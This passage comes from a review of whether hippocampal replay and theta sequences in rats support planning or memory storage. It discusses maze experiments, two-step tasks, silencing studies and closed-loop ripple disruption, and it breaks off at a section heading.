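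Replay may depict the path the rat will take or a path it will reject, and several other studies that Gillespie and colleagues review found both. Most of these experiments used a few fixed reward sites that the rats visited repeatedly, so nearly every place in the maze was both a past reward site and a possible future one.

### A maze that separates past from future

Gillespie and colleagues built a task to separate these. Their maze had a central box with eight arms, and only one arm at a time, the goal, gave a large reward. A rat began each trial at a home port in the box. It then had to hold its nose in one of two central ports, chosen at random, for between 2 and 20 seconds. This gave it time to replay and stopped it from learning one fixed series of movements. Then it visited a single arm and returned home. Once the rat found the goal, that arm remained the goal until it had given between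 4 and 15 rewards. The goal then moved without warning. Each block of trials therefore had a search phase, in which the rat tried different arms, and a repeat phase, in which it kept returning to the goal.

During the search phase, the arm the rat had just visited, the arm it was about to visit and the goal arm of the previous block were often all different. The researchers recorded from four trained rats and decoded activity during sharp-wave ripples in two-millisecond steps. Between 35 and 47 per cent of the ripples, depending on the rat, represented a part of the maze the rat was not in. By chance, each arm would account for 12.5 per cent of this remote replay.

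The previous goal accounted for about 20 per cent of remote replay before the choice, even though it no longer held a reward and the rat was about to go elsewhere. The arm that the rat had just visited was replayed less often than chance. The arm it was about to visit was replayed slightly more often than chance in two rats, but not in the others. The pattern changed little in the repeat phase, when the rats knew where the reward was. The previous goal still dominated replay, and replay of the current goal became consistently more frequent only after the rat had collected about five rewards there.

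Frank told the Simons Foundation that he had expected the results to support the planning hypothesis, and the team looked for a link between replay and behaviour in several other ways. If replay of the goal guides the rat, the rat should replay the goal less often before errors in the repeat phase. Three rats replayed the current goal about equally often before correct and wrong choices, and the fourth replayed it more often before wrong ones. A statistical model that used counts of replay of the past, future, current-goal and previous-goal arms barely distinguished correct trials from errors. The conclusion was the same when the team counted only the last replay before the choice, or only replay that ran outwards from the box.

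Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay helps to store memories. It favours places that have reliably given reward and places that the animal has not visited lately, and memories of unvisited places may be the most at risk of fading. Among arms that had never been the goal that day, the rats more often replayed those they had not visited for five trials than those they had visited in the last one or two. Replay also seemed to change too slowly to be adjusting the values that controlled the rats' choices. A rat's visits to an old goal fell back to the usual level within a few trials, while extra replay of it lasted through at least two more blocks.

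They suggest that planning may happen at other times, for example during theta sequences, and draw on the memories that replay has maintained. This would fit the sweeps down both arms, but Kay and colleagues could not reliably predict the rats' turns from theta activity. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* found that ripple sequences quickly came to represent a newly learned goal, but that theta sequences did not become directed towards it.

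It is less clear how far the result extends to other tasks. The eight-arm maze may not require much planning. In the repeat phase, a rat can succeed by remembering one arm and going back to it. In the search phase, it has no information about which untried arm holds the reward, so imagining them would not help. Every arm opens off the same box, so there is no route to work out, whereas Pfeiffer and Foster's rats had to find their way home from a new place each time. Pfeiffer told the Simons Foundation that replay may serve both memory and planning, with the balance depending on the task. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues had reached the same view in their review. György Buzsáki, whose group reported forward replay before runs in 2007, warned that minor changes to an experiment can cause enormous changes in the hippocampus.

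### Could the rats have been deliberating?

If replay doesn't match the animal's next choice, that may not be evidence against planning, since a deliberating animal should also replay the arms it rejects. On this view, another brain region evaluates the replayed options and makes the choice.

Gillespie and colleagues considered whether rats choose from a set of replayed options. Their rats replayed the arm they were about to choose less than once per trial on average, and on many trials not at all. They replayed old goals and other arms that no longer gave a reward far more often. If the rats were choosing among replayed options, those options often left out the arm they chose and included many they had no reason to consider. Another brain region might pick out the few relevant events, but Gillespie and colleagues knew of no evidence that any region does so. However, the recordings sample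 only a small share of the cells, so some replay of the chosen arm may have gone undetected.

The planning hypothesis could be reconciled with almost any result about which arms a rat replays. Replay of the arm the rat then enters can be interpreted as a plan it followed, replay of another arm as an option it rejected, and replay of two arms as a comparison between them. The storage hypothesis is nearly as flexible. On that account, a rat may replay a favourite arm because it has been rewarding, or a neglected arm because the rat has not been there recently. Gillespie and colleagues extend the latter explanation to places that a rat can see but has never been able to enter, which they treat as an extreme case of places not recently visited.

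It is also unclear whether activity representing an unchosen arm is about the future. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* argues that the hippocampus regularly represents alternatives to actual experience, "whether in the past, present or anticipated future". When a rat has just returned from the left arm, activity representing the right arm could correspond to where it might go next or where it might have gone instead.

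### What would a sharper prediction look like?

A deliberating animal should not merely represent its options. What it does next should depend on how good the represented option is. We can write this as a model of the odds that a rat chooses some arm A:

log odds(choose A) = a + b·H + c·R + d·(R × V)

H stands for the rat's history, including how well A has paid. R is 1 if the rat replayed A before choosing and 0 if it did not, and V is how much better or worse A currently is than the alternatives. If rats replay the route they are about to take, c should be positive. If they evaluate what they replay, d should be positive, because replaying an arm should make them more likely to choose it when it is good and less likely when it is bad. These two effects could cancel out on average and leave c near zero, so a simple match between replay and choice is a poor test of deliberation. If replay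 only maintains memories for later, both c and d should be zero once H includes everything relevant.

Gillespie and colleagues did not fit this model, but some of their comparisons come close to testing it. The previous goal had become a bad arm, so replaying it should have made the rats less likely to go there, but they were neither more nor less likely to do so after replaying it. The current goal was a good arm, but the rats did not choose correctly more often when they replayed it more. These results count against both deliberation and the simpler idea that rats replay the path they will take, at least for trained rats in this maze.

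If replay supports planning, it should also increase when planning is more useful. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in people in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*. Before a choice, replay of possible future paths was stronger when planning brought more benefit. After people had learned the outcome and had no further action to prepare, replay instead favoured paths they had visited less often recently. This later replay resembles what Gillespie and colleagues found in rats, but we would not expect the increase before the choice if replay only helped to store memories. The result supports the idea that replay has more than one function. It would be useful to repeat the eight-arm experiment with some trials on which the rat has to work out a new route.

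A third test concerns brain regions that might use the replay. Gillespie and colleagues describe a study by Shin, Tang and colleagues (2019) in which hippocampal replay before a choice did not predict the rat's path. But activity in the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions, was better coordinated when the replay depicted the path the rat then took. Perhaps the prefrontal cortex was selecting one of the options. However, the coordination appeared only once the rats had fully learned the task, when they produced less than one replay per trial. Gillespie and colleagues suspect that the coordination accompanies good performance without causing it.

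### Intention and history as common causes

Suppose a future experiment finds that replay predicts a rat's choices better than the rat's history does. The rat may already have decided, elsewhere in its brain, before the replay begins. That decision could then cause both the replay of the left path and the left turn. Replay would improve the prediction even if the rat would have gone left without it.

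In *Rhythmic coordination and ensemble dynamics in the hippocampal-prefrontal network*, rats used an odour to tell which way to go for a reward. Within a few hundred milliseconds, hippocampal activity differed between left and right trials and predicted the coming choice. The odour might have influenced the choice through the hippocampus, or it might have affected hippocampal activity and the choice separately.

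The ordinary firing of place cells as a rat runs also predicts its choices. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* decoded rats' choices well above chance while they were still on the central stem that all routes shared. About 35 per cent of the recorded cells in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, fired differently on left and right trips as the rats ran out towards the choice. As *The hippocampus as a generative model* explains, the firing of such "splitter cells" can depend on the animal's recent choices or on its upcoming goal. These are particularly hard to separate here because, when a rat alternates correctly, each determines the other.

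Hippocampal cells can predict an animal's destination without representing it. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* used a maze with four routes, two of which led to the same goal. Place cells near the start fired differently on those two routes, so they were not simply signalling the goal. The researchers could still predict the rat's destination from this firing, because each route led to only one place.

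Better records of the rat's history help only partly. Researchers can include the last few arms visited and the number of rewards in their models, but the rat may remember much more, and anything a model omits can still affect both replay and choice. Researchers also have no direct record of the rat's intention.

The lack of a correlation is not decisive either, because replay that has no effect on the next choice could still improve choices made an hour later, as Gillespie and colleagues propose. To test whether hippocampal activity contributes to a decision, researchers have to alter it while leaving the rat's history unchanged, either by silencing the region or by interrupting replay as it occurs.

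## What do lesions and silencing show about planning in brains?

If a rat uses its hippocampus to plan, it should plan worse when researchers destroy or silence that region. If the rat then fails a task that requires planning but can still do similar tasks that do not, the hippocampus probably contributes to planning.

Removing or silencing a region does not show which part of its activity mattered. Silencing the hippocampus stops replay and theta sequences, but it also stops the ordinary firing that tracks the animal's position, and it may keep the animal from recalling what it learned. The animal might choose badly because it does not know where it is, even if none of its place-cell sequences served as a plan.

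Early results gave little evidence that planning depends on the hippocampus. Vikbladh, Meager and colleagues (2019), in *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory*, note that hippocampal lesions have negligible effects on the standard lever-pressing revaluation tests. So rats do not need the hippocampus for every choice that depends on what an outcome is currently worth. They might still need it when an action leads to its outcome through an intermediate step, and a more recent task tests such choices.

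### The two-step task

The two-step task in effect repeats a small revaluation test on every trial. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) describes a version for rats. The rat pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. One opens a left outcome port 80 per cent of the time and a right outcome port 20 per cent of the time, and the other does the reverse. The rat must then enter the open outcome port, which may give it a drop of water. One outcome port gives water on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and these probabilities swap from time to time without warning. The links between choice ports and outcome ports never change. To do well, the rat has to keep track of which outcome port is more likely to give water and pick the choice port that usually opens it.

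The rare transitions distinguish planning from habit. Suppose that choice port A usually leads left and B usually leads right, and that the rat expects water half the time on either side. It picks A, happens to end up on the right, and gets water, so it raises its estimate for the right side from 0.5 to 0.7. A planner would combine these estimates with its knowledge of where each choice leads:

value of A = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54

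value of B = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66

A rat that plans should now be more likely to choose B, even though choosing A just led to a reward, whereas one that simply repeats rewarded actions would choose A again.

To measure planning, researchers fit a regression to a long series of choices. It gives each type of trial a weight w, which is positive if the rat tends to repeat its choice after such a trial and negative if it tends to switch. Miller and colleagues then calculate

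planning index = (w for common, rewarded + w for rare, unrewarded) − (w for common, unrewarded + w for rare, rewarded)

where "common" and "rare" refer to the transition. A tendency to repeat rewarded choices raises one weight in each bracket by the same amount, so it cancels out. So does a tendency to repeat every choice. All 19 rats in the 2022 study had a large positive index, and a model of their behaviour fitted no better when the researchers added habit-like learning from reward. The index still describes only a pattern of choices, and a later section considers whether an animal could produce that pattern without planning.

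### Hippocampal damage in rats and people

Miller, Botvinick and Brody used the rat version in 2017 to test two brain regions. They injected muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons, into either the dorsal (upper) hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region involved in valuing outcomes. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* reports that silencing either one made the rats rely less on planning. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex lowered the planning index but did not significantly change the other measures of the rats' choices, so the drug had not simply made them choose at random.

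Vikbladh and colleagues treat the hippocampal result as an exception to the earlier lesion studies. The result is good evidence that the hippocampus matters for this behaviour. But the drug acted for the whole session, so it could have affected how the rats learned from each outcome, how they remembered it or how they made the next choice. Only the last would be planning at decision time.

Vikbladh and colleagues tested people on a similar task. They compared 19 patients whose epilepsy surgery had removed the front of the temporal lobe on one side with 19 healthy controls of similar age and IQ. On average, the surgery had removed 63 per cent of the hippocampus in patients with right-sided surgery and 54 per cent in those with left-sided surgery. On each of 200 trials, participants chose one of two spaceships, each of which flew to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time. On the planet, they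 chose between two aliens, whose chances of giving a reward drifted slowly. The researchers measured planning by how much the effect of a reward on the next choice of spaceship depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, the same contrast as in the rats' index.

The controls mixed planning with habit, while the patients relied more on habit. This difference was only just statistically significant (z = 2.03, p = 0.043). A fuller model that took account of all earlier rewards gave a similar result (p = 0.036). Payoffs in this task hardly depend on strategy, so patients and controls earned about the same number of rewards, and their total scores would have shown no deficit.

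Patients who had lost more of the right hippocampus planned less, even after the researchers controlled for total lesion size (z = 2.83, p = 0.005). The left hippocampus showed no such relationship. This suggests that the hippocampus contributes to planning, but Vikbladh and colleagues call the link tentative. The surgery also removed parts of neighbouring structures, including the amygdala, and damage to these structures tended to vary together. Years of epilepsy may also have affected the patients' thinking, and their brains may have partly compensated for the loss.

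In a second test, set in a virtual arena, the patients were worse than controls at remembering where objects lay relative to the outer boundary, but just as good at remembering positions relative to a landmark. Among the controls, those who better remembered positions relative to the boundary also planned more. This relationship was weaker in the patients, and Vikbladh and colleagues conclude that planning and place memory probably share a mechanism. If so, the patients might have planned less because they had a poorer map of how things were connected, not because they had lost the ability to simulate a future.

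A lesion study can also miss a deficit if its task doesn't get healthy people to plan. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reports that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, another region involved in valuing options, looked less far ahead in a board game called Four-in-a-Row. The patients did no worse than other people on a two-step task. But the healthy volunteers showed no evidence of model-based planning on that task either, so the task could hardly have revealed a loss of planning in the patients.

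### Signals that do not drive the choice

Sometimes a brain region carries a clear signal about a choice even though the choice does not depend on that region. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of a monkey's parietal cortex carry strong signals about the choice the monkey is making. Yet when Katz and colleagues (2016) silenced LIP, the monkeys' decisions barely changed. The signals may reflect a decision that other regions make, or other regions may take over when LIP is silenced.

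*Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* (Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues, 2026) points out a similar mismatch in the hippocampus. Other researchers have recorded sequences leading to an important location while rats found their way home in an open arena, a task like Pfeiffer and Foster's. But silencing the hippocampus with drugs does not obviously impair homing. So even a close match between replay and the path ahead does not show that the rat needs replay to take that path.

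Miller and colleagues found a more specific mismatch in the orbitofrontal cortex. In models of decision-making, an animal can use expected values to choose, by comparing its options, or to learn, by comparing the reward it expected with the one it received. These uses are hard to separate in most tasks because animals choose between the same things they learn about. In the two-step task, however, rats choose between choice ports but learn the values of outcome ports.

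The researchers recorded 477 signals from single neurons or small groups of them in the orbitofrontal cortex of six rats. As a rat entered an outcome port, 36 per cent of these signals varied with the value the rat expected there, after the researchers accounted for its choices, rewards and other variables. At most 7 per cent varied with the difference in value between the two choice ports, and at most 13 per cent with the value of the choice port the rat had picked. The region therefore carried much more information about the value the rat was learning than about the values it was choosing between.

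They then silenced the region in nine other rats with *optogenetics*, which uses light to control neurons that carry a light-sensitive protein. Silencing from the moment a rat entered the outcome port until it finished its reward lowered the planning index on the next trial (p = 0.0007). Silencing from the end of the reward until the rat's next choice had no detectable effect (p = 0.64). The light had no significant effect in four control rats that lacked the protein.

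Timing alone doesn't settle the matter, because a rat might decide on its next choice as soon as it sees the outcome. Miller and colleagues therefore used a model to work out what each kind of damage would look like. In the model, a rat updates its estimate V of an outcome port after receiving reward R as follows:

new V = a × V + b × R + (1 − a − b) × m

Here m is the average reward from choosing at random, and a and b set the weights of the old estimate and the latest reward. The old estimate summarises all earlier outcomes, so lowering a weakens the influence of every past trial except the latest, while lowering b weakens only the influence of the latest. Damage to the process of choosing makes decisions noisier and weakens the influence of every past trial.

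The rats' behaviour matched the first of these patterns. When the researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex during an outcome, that outcome influenced the next choice about as much as usual (p = 0.2), but the two outcomes before it had less influence (p = 0.004 and p = 0.02). The region seems to supply the old estimate to a learning process elsewhere in the brain. This may not hold for all choices, since disrupting the same region in mice and monkeys has impaired decisions between differently flavoured drinks on the trials when it was disrupted.

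The result suggests that silencing the orbitofrontal cortex in the 2017 experiment lowered the planning index because the rats had poorer estimates to plan with, rather than because the region helps to evaluate the options. The hippocampal result from 2017 may have the same explanation, because the drug again acted throughout the session. To show that the hippocampus contributes to the choice itself, researchers have to leave it working while the animal learns and silence it only as the animal decides.

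### Silencing the hippocampus before a rat sets off

Gobbo and colleagues came close to doing this. Their rats searched for food in a square arena, 1.6 metres across, with six wells of sand. Each day only one well held food that a rat could reach, usually a different well from the day before. The rats found it during sample trials and had to return to it in choice trials 90 minutes later. Before every trial they waited in a start box at the edge of the arena until a door opened.

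The researchers trained rats on two versions of this task. In the *allocentric* (world-centred) version, the start box changed between trials, so a rat could not repeat the same movements and had to remember where the well was in the room. In the *egocentric* (body-centred) version, the rat started from the same box all day and could learn which direction to run. Curtains also hid the landmarks during the first 18 daily sessions of this version.

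Rats learned both versions about equally well. Gobbo and colleagues score performance as 1 minus the fraction of the five wrong wells that a rat digs in before finding the right one, so guessing gives 0.5 on average. Both groups reached about 0.95. When curtains hid the landmarks, the allocentric group fell to about chance, while the egocentric group did as well as before. The egocentric rats also did well when the researchers rotated both the start box and the correct well by 180 degrees, as we would expect if they were repeating a learned movement. The two groups therefore seemed to be using different strategies.

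The team used miniature microscopes to record calcium signals, which indicate when neurons are active, in the CA1 region of the hippocampus. For cells active in the last ten seconds before the rat left the start box, they checked where in the arena each cell normally fired. In both groups, many of these cells normally fired at one or more of the wells, up to 1.5 metres away. The allocentric rats had more such cells, and most of them represented a single well, while those in the egocentric rats often represented two or more.

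In the allocentric group, this activity was related to what the rats did next in several ways:

- Cells for the correct well were more active before correct trials than before errors.
- Cells for the well that the rat would visit first were active more often than chance, even before errors.
- On choice trials, the share of activity representing that first well grew as the moment of departure approached.
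- Some cells represented the same destination whichever box the rat started from, so they were not simply signalling a particular movement.

On the first sample trial of the day, the rat could not know where the food was. Cells for the correct well were active at about the chance level, but cells for the well that the rat would visit first were again more active than chance. Memory of that day's reward cannot explain this, but a preference from earlier days could, as could an intention already formed elsewhere in the brain.

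To test causation, the team trained new rats and used light to silence CA1 in both hemispheres. The light came on when a rat entered the start box, at least 35 seconds before it could leave, and went off as it entered the arena. Silencing made the allocentric rats choose less accurately than they did in sessions without light (nine rats, p < 0.001) but had no detectable effect on the egocentric rats (eight rats, p = 0.99). The light did not affect control rats, which lacked the light-sensitive protein. Leaving the light on for the whole trial lowered the allocentric rats' accuracy slightly further, but not significantly (p = 0.12), so most of the impairment came from silencing CA1 before the rats set off.

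The timing rules out several explanations that a permanent lesion would leave open. CA1 was working normally when the rats learned the location of the food, so the silencing can't have stopped them from storing it. CA1 was also not silenced while they ran, so the errors can't be explained by an inability to track their position. And because the same rats did well in sessions without light, lasting damage cannot explain the errors either.

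The egocentric rats' results rule out other explanations, such as the light distracting the rats or making them less hungry. These rats waited in the same kind of box under the same light, and they also had to remember something for 90 minutes and dig for food, so either effect should have shown up in them too. Gobbo and colleagues suggest that the allocentric task is more complex, and a harder task may be more sensitive to any disturbance. The two groups were similarly accurate beforehand, which counts against this explanation but doesn't exclude it.

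The egocentric rats provide another example of decodable activity that an animal does not need. Cells representing distant wells were active before the rats set off, though less precisely than in the other group, and silencing CA1 did not change the rats' choices.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about what the silenced activity represented. The light suppressed most of the recorded cells within its reach, whatever they represented, and it also reduced sharp-wave ripples. The affected cells would have included any that represented the start box. The researchers disoriented the rats before putting them in a box, and an allocentric rat, unlike an egocentric one, has to know which box it is in before it can work out which way to go. Silencing might therefore have impaired the allocentric rats' sense of where they were and left their representation of the goal intact. These rats could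 reorient themselves once they entered the arena, which Gobbo and colleagues suggest as one reason their accuracy stayed above chance.

The silenced allocentric rats also took longer to leave the box after the door opened. *Dorsal, but not ventral, hippocampal inactivation alters deliberation in rats* reports a related, subtle change in how rats hesitate at choice points in a maze when the dorsal hippocampus is silenced. We would expect rats to hesitate longer if silencing interfered with deliberation, but they might also hesitate because they were unsure where they were.

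Even if the rats' performance depended on the activity representing the goal, they may not have been planning in the full sense. On choice trials they had already found the food that day, so they could succeed by recalling one place and heading for it, without comparing wells or predicting what each would yield. Calcium imaging is also too slow to detect the rapid firing order of replay or theta sequences, so these recordings cannot show whether the rats mentally rehearsed possible routes.

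Finally, the team recorded from cells in some rats and silenced cells in others, so they could not check whether silencing did the most harm on trials when cells for the correct well would have been active. A direct test of content would be to activate the cells for one well and see whether the rat goes there, or to suppress only those cells and see whether it goes elsewhere.

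## What happens when replay or theta sequences are disrupted or induced as they occur?

In the start-box experiment, light silenced CA1 for at least 35 seconds, but a replay event lasts only a fraction of a second. Closed-loop disruption interrupts replay events one at a time, and place cells keep firing normally in between, so researchers can largely rule out that the animal chose badly because it did not know where it was.

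### How closed-loop disruption works

Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012), in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, used electrodes in CA1 to detect ripples. A computer filtered the signal to keep frequencies between 100 and 400 cycles a second. It continuously estimated the strength v of the filtered signal, together with its running average μ and standard deviation σ, and registered a ripple when

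v > μ + kσ

on at least two electrodes, with k between 4 and 6. The system also tracked the rat's speed and withheld stimulation during fast running, to avoid false detections.

When the equipment detected a ripple, it sent a 0.2-millisecond electrical pulse into a bundle of fibres that connects the two hippocampi. Such a pulse makes many hippocampal neurons fire at once and then fall silent for about 100 milliseconds. The pulses ended ripples within 25 milliseconds of their onset. After each pulse, the equipment waited at least 250 milliseconds before sending another.

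The method can't prevent a ripple entirely, because the equipment must first detect it. Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, measured a typical detection delay of 37 milliseconds with a similar system. By then, ripples longer than 100 milliseconds were about a third over, and shorter ones, three-quarters of the total, were more than half over. The first part of a replayed path may therefore still reach the rest of the brain.

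The pulse might also affect behaviour for reasons unrelated to ripples. It briefly silences the hippocampus whenever it arrives, and it could distract the animal or alter connections between neurons. Jadhav and colleagues therefore gave some rats the same pulses 150 to 200 milliseconds after each detection, when the ripple's activity had ended. These rats received similar stimulation in a similar state, but the pulses did not interrupt their ripples. If only the rats with interrupted ripples do worse, the timing of the pulse must matter.

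Even with this control, a ripple could affect choices in two ways. It might strengthen or reorganise a memory and so improve choices hours or days later, or it might supply information for the choice the animal is about to make. Only the second would be planning at decision time. Researchers who disrupt ripples throughout training cannot easily separate the two. A better test is to let the animal learn the task first, then switch disruption on and off between trials. An effect on the current choice should appear only on disrupted trials, whereas an effect on learning should build up and persist.

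### Awake ripples on the W-track

Jadhav and colleagues tested rats on a W-shaped track with three parallel arms. To earn milk at every stop, a rat had to visit the arms in the repeating order centre, left, centre, right. On an *inbound* trip, from either outer arm, it only had to return to the centre. On an *outbound* trip, from the centre, it had to choose the outer arm it had not just visited, so it needed to remember the previous trip.

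All 14 rats ran for eight days on a track that was new to them. Six had their ripples interrupted throughout, four received the delayed pulses, and four had no implants. The six rats with interrupted ripples made more errors on outbound trips than the eight controls, and each learned the outbound rule more slowly than every control. There are 3,003 ways to choose six rats out of 14, so a complete separation in either direction would occur by chance with a probability of 2/3,003, or about 0.0007. On inbound trips, the groups learned equally fast and reached similar levels of performance.

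The pulses did not impair inbound trips, so they probably didn't simply make the rats less motivated or less able to run the track. The rats' maps also seemed intact. Their place fields were as stable between sessions as those of the rats with delayed pulses (average correlations of 0.80 and 0.81), and pairs of cells reactivated normally during later rest.

A rat could fail an outbound trip because it had not learned the rule, had forgotten which arm it came from, or could not work out where to go next. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that replay gives the prefrontal cortex information about past and possible future locations. Their experiment could not separate the effects of losing these two kinds of information, because it interrupted ripples regardless of which path they represented.

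The researchers have some evidence that ripples matter for using the rule as well as for learning it. Three of the control rats had eight days to learn the rule while receiving delayed pulses, which left their ripples intact. The researchers then disrupted these rats' ripples for two more days, and their performance declined. But three rats is a small sample, and the decline could also mean that the rule needs constant refreshing and faded within the two days.

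Activity around the time of ripples can affect learning even when there is no route to plan. In *Disrupting neural activity related to awake-state sharp wave-ripple complexes prevents hippocampal learning* (Nokia, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2012), rabbits were taught to blink when a tone signalled a coming puff of air. Between trials, a light flashed whenever one rabbit produced a ripple. A partner rabbit saw the same flashes at the same times, whatever its own brain activity. The rabbits whose ripples triggered the flashes learned more slowly than their partners (p = 0.043). The flashes disturbed the activity just after each ripple rather than the ripple itself. Once the flashes stopped, the two groups learned equally well. So slower learning on the W-track would not by itself suggest that the rats had lost the ability to plan.

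### Trained rats that did not need their ripples

Deceuninck and Kloosterman tried to separate the role of ripples in learning from their role in the current choice. They taught rats the rules of a task before disrupting any ripples, then kept changing the locations that the rats had to remember. They used three tasks, with five rats in each.

One task tested memory within a single trial. A rat visited four randomly chosen arms of an eight-arm maze and then had to visit the other four without a mistake. The equipment interrupted ripples on about a third of trials, gave delayed pulses on another third and gave no pulses on the rest. The rats made no errors on 68 per cent of trials with disruption, 73 per cent with delayed pulses and 72 per cent with no pulses (p = 0.63).

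Another task tested memory over a day. Four of the eight arms held food on all 25 trials of a session, and the set changed between sessions. In the last ten trials, the rats made no errors on 74 per cent of trials in sessions with disruption (32 sessions), 80 per cent with delayed pulses (31 sessions) and 73 per cent with neither (19 sessions; p = 0.28). They also learned each new set equally fast in all three conditions.

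Unlike these two tasks, the W-track requires a rat to remember the order of its visits. Deceuninck and Kloosterman therefore added a task in which rats had to learn a new order for visiting four arms each day. They compared 23 sessions with disruption, 29 with delayed pulses and 31 with no pulses, and again found no significant difference in performance. (Their tables give somewhat different totals, including 31 disruption sessions for this task. They excluded sessions with too few visits, which may explain part of the difference.) Disruption did not make the rats slower or more hesitant in any of the tasks.

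The task with new arms on every trial is the most informative about planning, because the rats already knew the rules and disruption varied from trial to trial. If the rats had needed ripples to choose their next arm, they should have made more errors on the disrupted trials. The location of the ripples also fits poorly with last-moment planning, because about 85 per cent occurred at the reward platforms and only about 10 per cent on the central platform, where the rats chose between arms. The rats could still have planned their next visit while eating, but the equipment interrupted ripples there too.

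The weight of a null result also depends on whether the method could have detected an effect. Deceuninck and Kloosterman acknowledge that they had no positive control, meaning a task in which the same disruption did impair performance. They point out that ripple strength dropped sharply after the pulses, and that their laboratory had previously impaired rats' memories with the same method during sleep. Disrupting ripples in some rats on the W-track with the same equipment would have been more convincing. The estimates are also compatible with a moderate effect. On the disrupted trials of the first task, the 99 per cent confidence interval for error-free performance ran from 57 to 77 per cent.

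The rats might also have solved the tasks without the hippocampus, although earlier research had shown that the two tasks with no required order depend on it. The equipment could have missed some replay too. In *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, Widloski and Foster (2025) found that replay can occur without a ripple, so ripple-triggered pulses would leave some replay intact even if they disrupted every ripple.

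Deceuninck and Kloosterman conclude that awake ripples probably affect memory over hours or longer. This could explain the W-track result, since those rats were learning a new rule in a new place over several days. They also consider whether ripples support short-term memory only while a task is new. The three control rats that got worse after eight days on the W-track don't fit either explanation well, but three rats are too few to be conclusive. Deceuninck and Kloosterman propose switching disruption on and off between trials on the W-track to show whether ripples affect the next outbound choice.

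### Disturbing theta sequences while a rat runs

If trained rats can choose well without ripples, other hippocampal activity may guide them. Deceuninck and Kloosterman suggest theta sequences, which Joshi and colleagues disrupted on the W-track in *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay*.

Theta is continuous, so the equipment had to predict its phase instead of waiting for an event to begin. It measured the length of the last theta cycle and used it to time a flash of light to the rising part of the next one, when place cells normally fire least. The light activated neurons in the medial septum, a region that helps to set the theta rhythm, and these neurons made hippocampal cells fire at the wrong moment. In tests on a straight track, theta weakened within about 200 milliseconds. Individual cells still fired in their usual places, but the regular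 sweeps ahead of the rat, which normally occur about eight times a second, were largely disrupted.

The light came on only while the rats were running, during the first and last thirds of each session, which affected about 66 per cent of trials. The four rats with disrupted theta did much worse than eight controls on outbound trips (p = 0.01). Their choices between the outer arms were indistinguishable from random, and they tended to slow down and linger near the choice point. On inbound trips the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). Jadhav and colleagues had found the same division, but here the rats' ripples were intact. Joshi and colleagues found no change in the frequency or duration of ripples, or in the share that represented a continuous path. Normal replay was evidently not enough for these rats to learn the outbound rule.

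An earlier experiment separated theta sequences from replay less cleanly. Neuroscience News reports that when researchers disturbed the timing of place-cell firing as rats learned new routes, later replay of those routes lost its proper order, but replay of familiar routes was unaffected. The researchers intervened in the entorhinal cortex, the main source of cortical input to the hippocampus, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that the intervention may have affected replay through that region.

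The new result also has limits as evidence about planning. Stimulation began when the rats first saw the W-track, so they may never have learned the outbound rule. A reviewer points out, in comments published with the paper, that the same errors could reflect poor short-term memory for the last arm. The middle third of each session, when the light was off, might have helped separate these explanations, but theta had not fully recovered and the sequences remained disordered.

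The control also differed from the delayed pulses in the ripple experiments. Four of the control rats received the same light, but the light-sensitive protein or the optical fibre had missed its target, so the light had little effect on their brains. The other four came from an earlier study. None received equally effective stimulation at a different phase of theta, so the experiment doesn't show that the errors depended on the phase of the flashes. The medial septum also sends signals to regions outside the hippocampus, so the errors may not have come from changes in the hippocampus alone.

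Despite the disruption, the decoded position near the choice point still reached as far ahead of the rat as in controls, but at irregular times. So the rats could still represent places ahead of them, yet they chose at random. Perhaps other brain regions can use these representations only when they arrive in a regular rhythm. Or the rats may have failed because poorly timed firing interfered with learning, in which case the representations of places ahead had little to do with the failure.

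### Interrupting replay of one maze but not another

Much of the research on ripples concerns sleep. *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009) reports that rats did worse on a spatial task when researchers suppressed their ripples after training. *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* reports that disruption during sleep and rest impaired the rapid learning of new associations in four rats. In mice, strengthening ripples during sleep improved later recall, according to *Large sharp-wave ripples promote hippocampo-cortical memory reactivation and consolidation*. A sleeping animal has no choice to make, so these experiments are about memory. The researchers also disrupted or strengthened ripples regardless of what the animal was replaying.

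Gridchyn, Schönenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Assembly-specific disruption of hippocampal replay leads to selective memory deficit*, chose which replay events to disrupt by their content. According to IST Austria's *The librarian of memory* (2020), rats learned where food was hidden on two boards full of holes, A and B. While the rats slept, a computer decoded their hippocampal activity and determined within milliseconds which board it represented. Light immediately silenced the neurons if it was board A, while replay of board B continued. After waking, the rats had trouble finding the food on board A but not on board B.

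Board B is a better control than delayed pulses. The rat, its sleep, the implant and the brain region silenced by the light were the same for both boards, yet only one memory suffered. General harm to the hippocampus would have affected both. So the content of the interrupted activity mattered, which none of the ripple-triggered experiments could show.

It is less clear what replay did for the memory. When the rats returned to board A, the cells that had represented its reward locations no longer fired there, but the same pattern came back once the rats had relearned the task. In a thesis on the work, Gridchyn (2018) takes the findings as evidence that reactivation reflects memory consolidation. In IST Austria's account, the group's leader, Jozsef Csicsvari, argues instead that the memory was already stored and that replay helps the hippocampus find the right one later. Either way, the experiment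 tested recall after sleep, not a choice the rat was about to make. The decoder also distinguished only between two boards, whereas a test of planning would need to distinguish between paths within one maze.

### Prolonging ripples and training rats to produce more

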